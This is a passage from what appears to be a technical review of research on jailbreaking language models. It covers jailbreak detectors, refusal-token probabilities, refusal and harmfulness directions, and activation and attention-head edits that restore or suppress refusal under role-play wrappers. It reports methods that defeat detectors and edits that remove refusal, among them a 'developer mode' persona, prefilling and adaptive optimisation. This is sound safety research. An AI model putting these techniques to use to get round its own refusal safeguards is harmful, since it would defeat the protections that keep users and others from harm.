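The full method, which includes the instruction, raised the scores to 0.80 on Vicuna-7B and 0.94 on Vicuna-13B. On Vicuna-7B, the instruction alone raised the score from 0.16 to 0.79, while temperature scaling alone raised it only to 0.17. The effect in the three-token example therefore explains little of this increase. Chen and colleagues argue that the instruction has more influence on the first token after a harmless prompt, because a jailbreak prompt draws most of the model's attention. Their explanation of temperature scaling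 assumes temperatures above 1, but the full method worked best on Vicuna-13B at a temperature of 0.35.

The instruction can also make results worse. It lowered the score on Vicuna-13B from 0.90 to 0.72 against AdvPrompter, another automated attack that writes readable prompts.

Handwritten role-play and task framings show the same dependence on the model. The table gives AUROC scores for five such wrappers.

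| Wrapper | Llama-2-7B, no instruction | Llama-2-7B, full method | Vicuna-7B, no instruction | Vicuna-7B, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villainous persona | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| "Developer mode" persona | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Prescribed opening words | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| JSON output | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Encyclopaedia article | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

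The harmless prompts in these tests came from general collections of conversations, reasoning problems and language exercises. They did not include matched harmless requests in the same wrappers as the jailbreaks, so the detector may partly be responding to unusual or elaborate prompts. If so, harmless fiction with a detailed persona could trigger it as easily as an attack. The scores also measure how well the detector separates jailbreak prompts from harmless ones, not how well it predicts whether the answer will be unsafe.

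False alarms would be common even on the prompts tested. At the reported threshold for Vicuna-7B, the full method caught 67.7% of AutoDAN prompts and flagged 22.6% of harmless ones. If one prompt in a hundred were an AutoDAN jailbreak, the method would raise about 33 false alarms for every correct one.

Chen and colleagues tried to improve the detector by replacing the written instruction with a set of vectors trained to lower confidence on jailbreaks and raise it on harmless prompts. They trained the vectors on optimised attacks, including AutoDAN. On Vicuna-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.997 for AutoDAN but only from 0.80 to 0.86 for handwritten prompts. Averaging the confidence over several opening tokens helped in some cases but made detection of AutoDAN much worse.

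An attacker who knows the detector can optimise against it. An attack optimised with full access to Vicuna-7B and the detector reduced the AUROC to 0.48, no better than guessing. When Chen and colleagues optimised the attack on a different model and transferred it to Vicuna-7B, the AUROC was still about 0.9.

### Adding up refusal openings

Confidence ignores which token is likeliest, so a firm refusal and a firm acceptance can look the same. A more direct measure is the total probability of openings that refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* defines it for a request x as

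P_refuse(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over a fixed list of refusal openings y.

The probability of an opening with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given those before it. Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.05 as the first token. After "I", it gives "cannot" 0.60 and "can't" 0.30, treating each as one token. The total probability of "I cannot", "I can't" and "Sorry" is then 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.77. No opening on the list should be the beginning of another, because answers that start with the longer one would be counted twice.

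*Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, scores refusal from the first token alone. The score is the log-odds ln[R/(1 − R)], where R is the total probability of all refusal tokens. If R falls from 0.99 to 0.70, the score falls from 4.60 to 0.85, although the most likely opening may still be a refusal. The score can therefore show that a wrapper has weakened refusal before the answer changes.

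A single token can be enough to identify a refusal if refusals begin the same way. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, treats "I" as a workable sign of refusal because common refusals typically begin with it. On harmless requests, "Here" had the highest average probability as the first token, at only 0.26. The average could be low even if the model was confident on each request, because the most likely first token could differ between requests.

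*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked whether the first token identifies refusals on open-ended questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. It treated "I" as the sign of refusal for Llama-3.1-8B, and "I" or "As" for Qwen3-8B, which sometimes begins with "As a language model". The large majority of refusals began with these tokens, and almost none of the compliant answers did. Llama's other answers most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%).

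The check covers open-ended questions without role-play. In multiple-choice questions that require a letter, the format itself suppressed refusal, according to the paper. A low probability of "I" as the first token on these questions partly reflects the required form of the answer.

### Why the total can mislead

A list of openings may miss some refusals and match some answers that aren't refusals. In the example above, leaving out "can't" would lower the total from 0.77 to 0.53 with no change in the model. The list in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* includes "No," and "It is not accurate", which can begin a correct answer to a factual question.

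Even when one phrase accounts for most refusals, its probability may predict refusal poorly. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured the log probability that Llama-3.2-3B begins with "I can't", counting both forms of the apostrophe. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 answers. But its probability predicted refusal with an AUROC of only 0.764, so in about 24% of random pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, the answered prompt would rank higher. The 88% figure describes only refusals, so it doesn't show how much probability the phrase gets on prompts that the model answers.

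Personas make both kinds of error more likely. A model playing the clerk in a disreputable clinic could refuse to forge a doctor's note with "Not in my clinic", which a standard list would miss. It could also begin "I can't say no to an old friend" and then write the note, which the list would count as a refusal. The single token "I" is even less reliable here, because characters often speak in the first person. If a wrapper lowers the total, the model may have become more willing to help or may only be refusing in different words. Comparing harmful and matched benign requests in the same wrapper would help separate these effects, but a harmful request could still draw a refusal in character, which the list might miss.

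The outcome can also differ from what the opening suggests. An answer may start with "Sure, I can explain the rules on medical certificates" and then decline to forge one. A first-token measure would count this as compliance. It would also count the "I cannot, but ..." answers described in *SafeCOMM* as refusals, even though they go on to comply.

First tokens are also unreliable for harmless tasks. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the option letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written answer. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, the two differed in 51.4% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model's accuracy was 41.0% when judged by its written answers and 34.9% by the first token. The two tended to agree more often in larger models.

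Reading further into the answer solves some of these problems and creates others. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) generates five possible continuations of 15 tokens each and multiplies the probability of each by a value for its content:

| Content of the continuation | Value |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | 1 |
| Partial refusal | 0.5 |
| Signs of both refusal and compliance | 0 |
| No known phrase | −0.5 |
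| Full compliance | −1 |

This method records mixed answers, but if a character refused in unusual words, the refusal would match no known phrase and count as likely compliance. The weighting also favours predictable wording. If each of the 15 tokens in a continuation has a probability of 0.8, the whole continuation has a probability of only about 0.035, so five continuations may represent a small share of what the model could write.

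*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) instead searches the complete answer for twelve refusal phrases. This method catches a refusal that follows an agreeable opening, but it also counts a forged note containing "I apologize for the short notice" as a refusal.

Even a correct refusal score doesn't measure harm, which is why Chowdhury and colleagues counted harmful answers separately.

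*Refusal Tokens* (2024) avoids the problem of varied wording by training the model to begin every refusal with one special token and every other answer with another. A developer can then read the refusal token's probability and set a threshold for it. Training doesn't guarantee that the text after the token will match it, so the paper still used a language model to judge whether the answers were refusals.

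## Experiments on the model's internal state where the answer begins

A low probability of refusal at the first token has at least two possible explanations. The model's hidden states may not represent the request as harmful, or they may represent it as harmful without leading to a refusal. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by comparing and editing hidden states at different tokens of the prompt.

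### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on a 2024 result from Arditi and colleagues, described in *Minionese* (2026). They found that removing a single direction from a chat model's hidden states suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Many papers compute this direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, but *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* subtracts the average hidden state for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused. The two methods should give similar results if the model refuses almost everything harmful and little else. Otherwise, the direction from the first method reflects the topic of the request as well as whether the model refuses it.

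The choice of token also matters. For Qwen3-8B, the same paper compares the direction with the hidden state at the last token before the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, it uses the token four positions earlier, which in Llama's standard template is the marker that closes the user's turn. Two papers that report on "the refusal direction" may therefore have measured different things.

Refusal also seems to involve more than one direction. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones containing infinitely many directions in 2025, all of which can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's capabilities. The directions differed, though those for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to the rest.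 But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. An edit that brings refusals back therefore shows that the chosen direction can produce them, but other directions might do so equally well.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* started from the observation that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the user's message are missing. The model has read the whole request by the end of the user's message, so some of the processing that leads to refusal seems to happen at the template tokens. The paper compared hidden states at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template.

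It first located two clusters of hidden states, one for harmful requests that the models refused and one for harmless requests that they answered. Then it checked which cluster was closer to the hidden states for the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests they answered and harmless requests they refused. None of the requests had a jailbreak wrapper.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
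|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token of the template they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. These clusters alone don't prove that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because its assessment of the request could have changed between the two tokens.

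The paper therefore ran steering tests with a harmfulness direction calculated at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction calculated at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But adding either one to the models' internal state during a harmless request made them refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show what each direction represents.

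To tell them apart, the paper used a test in which the model was asked whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. The paper's conference slides show the typical results.

| Request | Edit | Answer without the edit | Answer with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No | No |
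| Harmful | Reverse the harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Add the refusal direction | Certainly | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answers in the way a change in the model's judgment would. The refusal direction led to "No" for both harmful and harmless requests, even though answering "No" for a harmful request meant calling it harmless. This is strong evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent harmfulness.

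This result is weaker evidence that the model's judgment stayed the same. "No" is a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction could make the model write "No" regardless of its judgment. Replying to a reader's related point online, the paper's team said the direction may directly elicit refusal words, which doesn't necessarily mean the model is declining to answer. Using neutral answers such as "A" and "B", and swapping their meanings in half the trials, would separate the judgment from the choice of word.

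The paper also examined jailbreak prompts, including adversarial suffixes, persuasion and ready-made templates. These prompts generally weakened the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them.

### Doubts about the harmfulness signal

A direction that separates harmful from harmless examples may reflect a trivial difference between them, such as their final token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last token of the instruction in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained the measurements. This can happen if, for example, more of the harmless instructions end with a full stop. After the paper adjusted for the final token, the measurements still correlated at 0.74 between models trained with the same recipe, in the subset of recipes it checked.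 The models therefore shared some signal beyond the final token, though it could come from other features of the wording.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested whether a harm score calculated from a model's hidden states reflects the request or the model's upcoming refusal. They studied 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their main test uses prompts that one model refuses and another answers.

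Suppose models A and B each have a harm score. For each model, the test calculates how well the score separates refused from answered prompts, as an AUROC. The statistic is

Π = AUROC_A + AUROC_B − 1.

If the scores depend only on the text, both models' scores rank the prompts in the same order. B answered every prompt that A refused, so an AUROC of 0.7 for A means 0.3 for B, and Π is zero. If each model's scores instead predict its own decisions with an AUROC of 0.7, Π is 0.4. For comparison, using the probability that the model's first token opens a refusal as the score gave a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

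The results supported the separation. Scores from the end of the instruction were largely independent of each model's decisions, while scores from the end of the template varied with them. The models may still share part of what leads them to refuse, which this test can't detect.

But the harmfulness signal was fragile. Mishra and colleagues rewrote harmful and harmless prompts with new wording, persuasive framing and jailbreak-style wrappers. In every model, the original detection method from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, applied at the end of the instruction, then ranked the prompts by harm less accurately than a simple classifier based on word counts. Scores from the end of the template did better, catching 44% of harmful prompts, while the model's own refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. But part of that gain came from unusually worded refusals that the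 phrase search had counted as answers.

### How role-play changes the harm signal

Chowdhury and colleagues measured how adding a wrapper around an unchanged request affects these signals. They compared each harmful request with a matched benign one, which reduces the influence of superficial cues such as the final token.

For each request, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the request's own tokens and, separately, over the assistant-start tokens. They then averaged over requests and subtracted the benign average from the harmful one. The result is a vector that describes how the model distinguishes harmful from benign requests at that place and layer. They call it a harmful–benign contrast. Let r be the contrast without the wrapper and δ the contrast with it. The projection score is

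ρ = (δ·r) / (r·r).

A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong along the original direction as before. A score of 0 means none of the contrast remains along that direction, although the model may still distinguish the requests in some other way.

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and the contrast without the wrapper is (4, 3) at both the request and the assistant-start tokens. With the wrapper, it becomes (3.2, 2.4) at the request and (0, 1) at the assistant-start tokens.

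- At the request, ρ = (3.2 × 4 + 2.4 × 3) / (4² + 3²) = 20/25 = 0.80.
- At the assistant-start tokens, ρ = (0 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 25 = 0.12.

In this example, the wrapper leaves most of the contrast at the request but little where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues found much the same in real models. Among requests that the model refused without a wrapper, they compared those it answered when wrapped with those it still refused. The table gives the average scores on AdvBench over the last quarter of the layers.

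| Model | Request, refusal reversed | Request, refusal held | Answer's start, refusal reversed | Answer's start, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

On HarmBench, three of the four models scored 0.79–0.85 at the request when a wrapper reversed the refusal. At the start of the answer, they scored 0.17–0.25 when the refusal was reversed and 0.35–0.40 when it held. There are no figures for held refusals for the fourth model, Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off, because every wrapper reversed all of its refusals.

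The request scores hardly differ between reversed and held refusals, so a weaker harm signal at the request probably doesn't explain the reversals. The scores at the start of the answer do differ. Some groups of held refusals were very small, such as Llama's under the academic wrapper, which had only four requests. But the difference remained when Chowdhury and colleagues left out the small groups and scored both outcomes with the same reference contrast, taken from separate requests.

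A score can fall because the contrast shrinks or because it changes direction. In the two-dimensional example, the contrast's length at the answer's start falls from 5 to 1, a ratio of 0.2. Its cosine similarity with the original direction is 0.6, and 0.2 × 0.6 gives the score of 0.12. Both changes occurred in the real models. For Llama's reversed refusals on AdvBench, the contrast shrank to 29% of its original length on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. Shrinkage differed more consistently between reversed and held refusals. The contrast shrank more for reversed refusals in all 20 comparisons across models, wrappers and benchmarks, while its cosine similarity was lower in only 13.

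### What the scores can establish

The low scores at the start of the answer are partly to be expected from the models' behaviour alone. Without a wrapper, the models refuse the harmful requests in this comparison and answer nearly all the benign ones, so the contrast includes the difference between being about to refuse and being about to answer. That difference disappears when the wrapper gets the model to answer the harmful request too. The low scores therefore confirm that the outcome is visible before the first token, but they don't show how the wrapper produced it.

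The high scores at the request are also partly guaranteed, because these models process text from left to right. The persona and the scenario's opening can change the hidden states at the request, but the closing instructions can't, because they come after it. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the comparison doesn't isolate a failure to pass information from the request to the answer.

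No single score separates refusals from answers, either. With the historical wrapper, Llama averaged 0.26 at the start of the answer on AdvBench requests it no longer refused. With the military wrapper, it averaged only 0.15 on requests it still refused, though there were only five.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that the harm signal survives at the request, which seems to conflict with the fragile signal that Mishra and colleagues found. The results may differ because the studies measured different tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the request itself, while Mishra and colleagues used the last token of the whole user message, which in a wrapped prompt can belong to the closing instructions. A model could represent the harm clearly at the request and less clearly by the end of a long wrapper. The two studies also used different prompts and scores, so measuring the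 signal in both places on the same prompts would be a better test.

### Restoring and removing the signal

To find out whether the state at the answer's start affects refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues edited it without changing the prompt. Their repair edit adds the missing part of the contrast, r − δ, to the hidden states of a wrapped harmful request at every assistant-start token:

h becomes h + α(r − δ).

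In the two-dimensional example, r − δ = (4, 3) − (0, 1) = (4, 2). With α = 1, the edit restores the average contrast to (4, 3). With α = 1.5, it overshoots to (6, 4), which has a projection score of 1.44.

The team tried this at each layer with several strengths. On AdvBench, the best settings restored refusal in 100% of cases for Llama under all four wrappers, in 92.3–100% for Gemma and in 71.1–100% for Qwen2.5. These settings all used an α between 1.5 and 3, so the strongest results came from adding more than the missing contrast.

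The removal edit has the opposite aim and is applied to harmful requests without a wrapper. It uses the earlier formula for removing a direction to subtract α times the part of each hidden state that lies along r. With the best settings, Llama and Qwen2.5 stopped refusing 89.1–96.8% of the requests across the two benchmarks, and Gemma stopped refusing 55.5–75.5%. An α of 1 removes that part of the state completely, but these settings used an α of 2 to 3, which reverses it. For example, the edit that produced the 96.8% figure used α = 2, which turns a component of +5 into −5. The model may therefore have stopped refusing because the edit pushed it strongly towards answering, not just because a refusal signal was missing.

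Qwen3's results were less predictable. Repair raised its refusal rate on AdvBench by 100 percentage points with the historical wrapper and by 99.2 with the simulated-attack wrapper, but by only 0.2 with the military one. Removal lowered the refusal rate by at most 6.4 points on AdvBench and 33.7 on HarmBench.

These edits provide causal evidence, but the team calculated the directions from the same requests it used to measure the effects, and then reported the best of many settings. The percentages are therefore likely to be too high for new requests. In the repair tests, the team edited only harmful prompts, so the results don't show how many harmless requests the same edit would make the model refuse. The earlier study of prefilling found that a replacement state from a benign case can also restore refusal, so adding random vectors of the same length would be a useful control.

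### Undoing the effect of one part of the wrapper

In a later experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues built the edits from one set of requests and tested them on another, and they also included the matched benign requests. They took the average assistant-start state for harmful prompts without a given part of the wrapper, such as the scenario, and subtracted the average for prompts with it. They then added a multiple of this difference to the hidden states of new prompts that contained the part. The edit moved the model's state towards what it would have been without the scenario, although the text still included it.

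The table gives the results in percentage points for 258 AdvBench pairs without a persona. Each result is an average over two wrappers and two layers, with one layer edited at a time.

| Model | Scenario edit: harmful answers | Scenario edit: benign refusals | Instructions edit: harmful answers | Instructions edit: benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 | −29.4 | +2.7 |
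| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 | −33.1 | +34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 | −10.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 | −35.0 | +6.9 |

Both edits reduced harmful answers in every model, but sometimes with serious side effects. In Gemma, the scenario edit raised refusals of benign requests from 1.2% to 88.6%. This is understandable because the edit was based on harmful prompts alone, so it captured everything the scenario changed in the model's state rather than only its effect on the difference between harmful and benign requests.

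The increase in refusals of benign requests also depended on the layer edited. With the military wrapper, the scenario edit at one layer of Llama lowered harmful answers from 91.5% to 60.5% and raised benign refusals by only 1.2 points. The same edit at the next layer lowered harmful answers to 0.4% but raised benign refusals by 65.5 points.

An edit can make answers to benign requests worse without causing refusals. In Qwen2.5, the instructions edit caused no benign refusals, but with the simulated-attack wrapper it raised the share of benign answers that were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant by 25–30 percentage points. In Gemma, one scenario edit raised the share of useful answers to benign requests from 9.3% to 43.4%, even though the model now refused every request. The judge counted a refusal as useful if it offered a safe alternative. Before the edit, 81.8% of Gemma's answers were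 repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, so it is hard to tell how the edits would affect a model that was answering well.

When the prompt also contained a persona, the scenario edit still lowered the rate of harmful answers by 68.1 points in Gemma, but only by 14.1 in Llama and 10.1 in Qwen2.5, and it had almost no effect in Qwen3. The instructions edit lowered the rate by 10.4 points in Gemma and had little effect in the other models. In the behavioural experiments, a persona seemed to supply some of the same context as the other parts. If so, undoing one part's effect would leave enough of that context for the model to comply.

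The test requests were not used to make these edits, so the results are better evidence than the repair and removal figures. The requests were not completely unseen, however. Chowdhury and colleagues found that 230 of the 258 pairs had appeared in their earlier analyses, which may have influenced which layers they considered.

### The refusal signal during generation

These edits apply only at the assistant-start tokens. The model then writes its answer without further intervention, up to 256 tokens in the component experiment. The effect could last because the edit changes the first few words and the rest follows from them, as shallow alignment predicts, or because the model keeps using the edited states while it writes. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by applying the repair edit and then prefilling an agreeable opening. If the model still refused, the first words could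 not be the whole explanation.

The model's state at the start of the answer doesn't fully determine what follows. As described earlier, Lyu and colleagues got harmful answers by inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal that had already begun. *HARC* extends the measurements to the tokens of the answer and finds that the harm signal may rise as the model writes, even if it was low for the prompt. A detector that stops at the first token would miss these cases.

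In reasoning models, measurements at the assistant-start tokens show the model's state before it has reasoned about the request. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated their measurements on Qwen3 with reasoning on. For reversed refusals, the scores at these tokens were 0.07 on AdvBench and 0.01 on HarmBench, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 with reasoning off. The wrapper had therefore weakened the original contrast before the model began reasoning. The contrast was longer than with reasoning off but less aligned with the original direction, so the model may have distinguished harmful from benign requests differently.

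Reasoning didn't restore many refusals. The share of harmful answers fell from 97.4% to 91.6% on AdvBench and stayed at about 89% on HarmBench. The drop on AdvBench may overstate the benefit, because when the reasoning reached the length limit, the final answer was empty and didn't count as harmful.

In some poorly aligned reasoning models, probes detect a strong intention to refuse throughout the reasoning until the last tokens before the answer, when it drops sharply. Measurements at the start of the reasoning can't detect that drop.

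### Wrappers that hide the request

Chowdhury and colleagues left every request in plain words. Their results may not apply to requests that are written in cipher, posed as puzzles or split into fragments, because the tokens of such requests may carry little signal of harm until the model decodes them.

Results from *HARC* are consistent with such a difference. *HARC* describes each attack by its effect on two signals, harmfulness and refusal, and finds that suppressing either one can be enough for a jailbreak. When attacks are plotted by these two signals, different classes occupy separate regions. Readable role-play would probably fall in the region where harmfulness stays high and refusal drops. Hidden requests might instead start with low harmfulness, which could rise once the model begins to write out the decoded content.

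Researchers could test this with the puzzle benchmark of Berezin and colleagues by measuring the harmfulness signal in the versions with and without the solution, at the end of the prompt and after each token of the answer. If hiding the word keeps the model from recognizing the request as harmful, the signal should be weaker in the version without the solution until the model works out the word. If the signal is equally strong in both versions from the start, the task itself probably weakens refusal, as role-play appears to do.

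## Tracing an unsafe answer to parts of the prompt and the model

Edits to whole hidden states show that the model's state at the start of the answer affects refusal, but not which words of the prompt led to that state or which parts of the model carried their influence. Researchers have four main methods for finding out.

| Method | What the researcher does | What a clear result shows |
|---|---|---|
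| Segment removal | Deletes part of the prompt and runs the rest | The deleted text mattered, given the text that stayed |
| Gradient saliency | Calculates how a small change at each prompt token would affect the first token of the answer | The first token is sensitive to that part of the prompt |
| Component replacement | Replaces one component's output with its output from a refused run | That output influences the answer |
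| Minimal explanation | Searches for the fewest internal changes that restore refusal | Those changes are enough for that prompt |

### Deleting text and measuring sensitivity

To test a segment of a prompt, a researcher deletes it, leaves the rest unchanged, and generates the answer again. Repeating this over many requests gives the segment's average effect. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models. But a segment's effect depends on the text that remains, as the eight-combination experiment showed.

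Gradient saliency doesn't require a new run for every deletion. It starts from a score for the first token, such as the log-odds of a refusal. After the model has read the prompt, the software works backwards through the network and calculates a gradient g for each prompt token. The gradient describes how the score responds to a very small change in that token's hidden state h. For a larger change from h to h′, the predicted effect on the score is

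g · (h′ − h).

If g is (0.5, −2) and the change is (−1, 0.25), the prediction is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

Such predictions can be badly wrong for large changes. Suppose the probability of refusal is σ(z) and z is 8, which gives a probability of 0.9997. The curve is almost flat there, so the gradient predicts that lowering z by 10 would reduce the probability by only about 0.003, when it would actually fall to 0.12. Using the log-odds as the score avoids this problem, but the predictions can still be wrong because the rest of the network is not linear either.

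*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) compared gradient-based predictions with the actual effects of 28,000 small edits to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.81, with larger errors in the earliest layer tested. Gradients are therefore useful for choosing which edits to test, but the evidence of a cause comes from making the edit and measuring its effect.

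### Replacing components in Llama-3.1-8B

Each layer of a language model contains two modules. The attention module moves information between tokens through parallel units called heads (32 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B). The feed-forward module then processes each token separately. Both modules add their outputs to the token's hidden state, so a researcher can replace one output without replacing the others.

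Chowdhury and colleagues used this to look for the components through which the scenario and the closing instructions affect Llama. For the scenario, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run a request with the closing instructions but without the scenario, and record a component's output at every assistant-start token.
2. Run the same request with both parts, and insert the recorded output in place of the component's own.
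3. Let the rest of the model compute normally and write an answer.
4. Compare this answer with the unedited answer to the same prompt.

They also reversed the transfer, inserting outputs from the prompt with the scenario into the run without it. All the prompts used the simulated-attack wrapper without a persona. They screened the modules in eight layers, then individual heads, and fixed their choices before testing them on the same 258 AdvBench pairs used for the hidden-state edits. The table gives the change in harmful answers in percentage points. Layer and head numbers start at zero.

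| Component replaced | Part of the wrapper | Output from the run without the part | Output from the run with the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 4, 5 and 7 in layer 15 | Scenario | −56.2 | +20.5 |
| Feed-forward module in layer 10 | Closing instructions | −33.3 | +10.9 |
| Heads 4, 13 and 22 in layer 12 | Closing instructions | −29.5 | +1.2 |

Random groups of heads from the same layers reproduced the reductions only when they included a selected head. The three reductions are also fairly robust to judging errors. Eliminating the largest would require at least 145 wrong labels out of 516, and eliminating the smallest would require 76. Three wrong labels would eliminate the 1.2-point increase.

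The side effects are harder to assess because 57.4% of Llama's answers to the matched benign requests were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before any edit.

Chowdhury and colleagues then tested what the scenario heads respond to. Llama's answers depended heavily on whether the scenario asked how to carry out an activity or asked for an analysis of it. Copying the heads' outputs from "carry out" prompts into "analysis" prompts lowered the rate of harmful answers by 43.8–59.4 points. But copying outputs between differently worded analysis prompts also changed the rate, so the heads may respond to particular wording rather than to the difference between doing and analysing.

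Another experiment tested whether the feed-forward module in layer 10 acts through the heads in layer 12. If it does, holding the heads at their original outputs should weaken the effect of replacing the module, but doing so made no difference. On 32 requests, replacing both reduced harmful answers by 53.1 points, compared with 40.6 for the module alone and 34.4 for the heads alone. The components have a combined influence, but the experiments did not establish a pathway between them. A pathway is still possible, because the module could act through the heads and other components at the same time.

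### Heads that favour refusal or continuation

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for attention heads responsible for a jailbreak closely related to prefilling. The prompt includes a short text that invites the model to start answering. The models usually refused when this text was inside the user's turn, but complied much more often when it came after the marker that ends the turn.

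The team ranked heads by swapping one head's output at a time between the two versions and measuring how the token probabilities changed. The paper seems to contain an error, because it describes inserting outputs from the jailbreak into the refused run, and in that direction its formula would give the highest scores to heads that have no effect.

As a separate test of each selected head, the team set its output to zero and counted successful jailbreaks. They called the head a safety head if success rose and a continuation head if success fell. They then amplified the heads instead of zeroing them. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent.

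| Requests | No change | Three safety heads × 5 | Three continuation heads × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.4 | 64.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 16.0 | 63.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 16.0 | 92.0 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak comes from a conflict between the model's tendency to continue text and its safety training, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. However, they named the heads based on their effect on jailbreaks, so the table shows that the two groups have opposite effects but not that the "continuation" heads are responsible for continuing text. If they are, weakening them should also make the model worse at continuing harmless text.

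Safety heads also seem to have different functions in different models. The team used a version of the harm-judgment test described earlier, in which a refusal word means "harmless". Setting the safety heads to zero reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, it changed nothing, but amplifying the heads fivefold reduced the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. The safety heads in Llama-2 therefore seem to help recognise harm, while those in Qwen2.5 mainly push the model towards refusal words, even when that answer is wrong.

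These experiments stopped each answer after 32 tokens, so they could miss harmful content that appeared later. They also did not include role-play.

### Separating harmful words from wrapper words

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of information from the tokens it reads. This makes it possible to divide the output between the harmful request and the wrapper. If aₖ is the head's attention to token k, uₖ the information it takes from that token and r the refusal direction translated into the head's own coordinates, the contribution of a group of tokens is

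C = Σₖ aₖ(uₖ · r), summed over the tokens in the group.

The contributions of the request and the wrapper add up to the head's total. If the request contributes +0.1 and the wrapper −1.5, the total is −1.4, and all the movement away from refusal comes from the wrapper.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, applied this method to Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They used pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered its jailbreak version. About 10,000 attacks produced only 176 such pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

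Some attention heads contributed to refusal on plain harmful requests but much less under attack. Llama-3 had 21 of these "compromised" heads and Llama-2 had 20, mostly in the first four layers. Another 17 heads in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2, mainly in the middle layers, contributed more to the refusal signal under attack than without it. This helps explain how a model can answer a harmful request while parts of it still carry a strong safety signal.

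In this split, the difference between the groups came from the wrapper words. Their median contribution was about −1.5 standard deviations in the compromised heads and +1.5 in the others. The harmful words contributed little in either group, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero.

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so when it attends more to the wrapper, it has less attention left for the request. This may be partly why the harmful words contribute so little. A wrapper can therefore weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the harmful words, by adding an opposing signal, or both. The split directly measures only the opposing signal.

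To test whether the compromised heads can cause unsafe answers, Yin and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from their outputs on plain harmful requests. Editing eight heads raised attack success from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2, while editing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few particular heads is enough to produce jailbreak-like answers, but the team acknowledges that real attacks may also work in other ways. The analysis pooled optimised suffixes with several kinds of readable attack, so it provides no separate result for role-play.

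### The smallest set of changes that restores refusal

Studies of attention heads usually report averages over many prompts. Kumar and Ahuja instead try to explain why one jailbreak worked. Their method, LOCA ("local, causal explanations"), compares the jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused.

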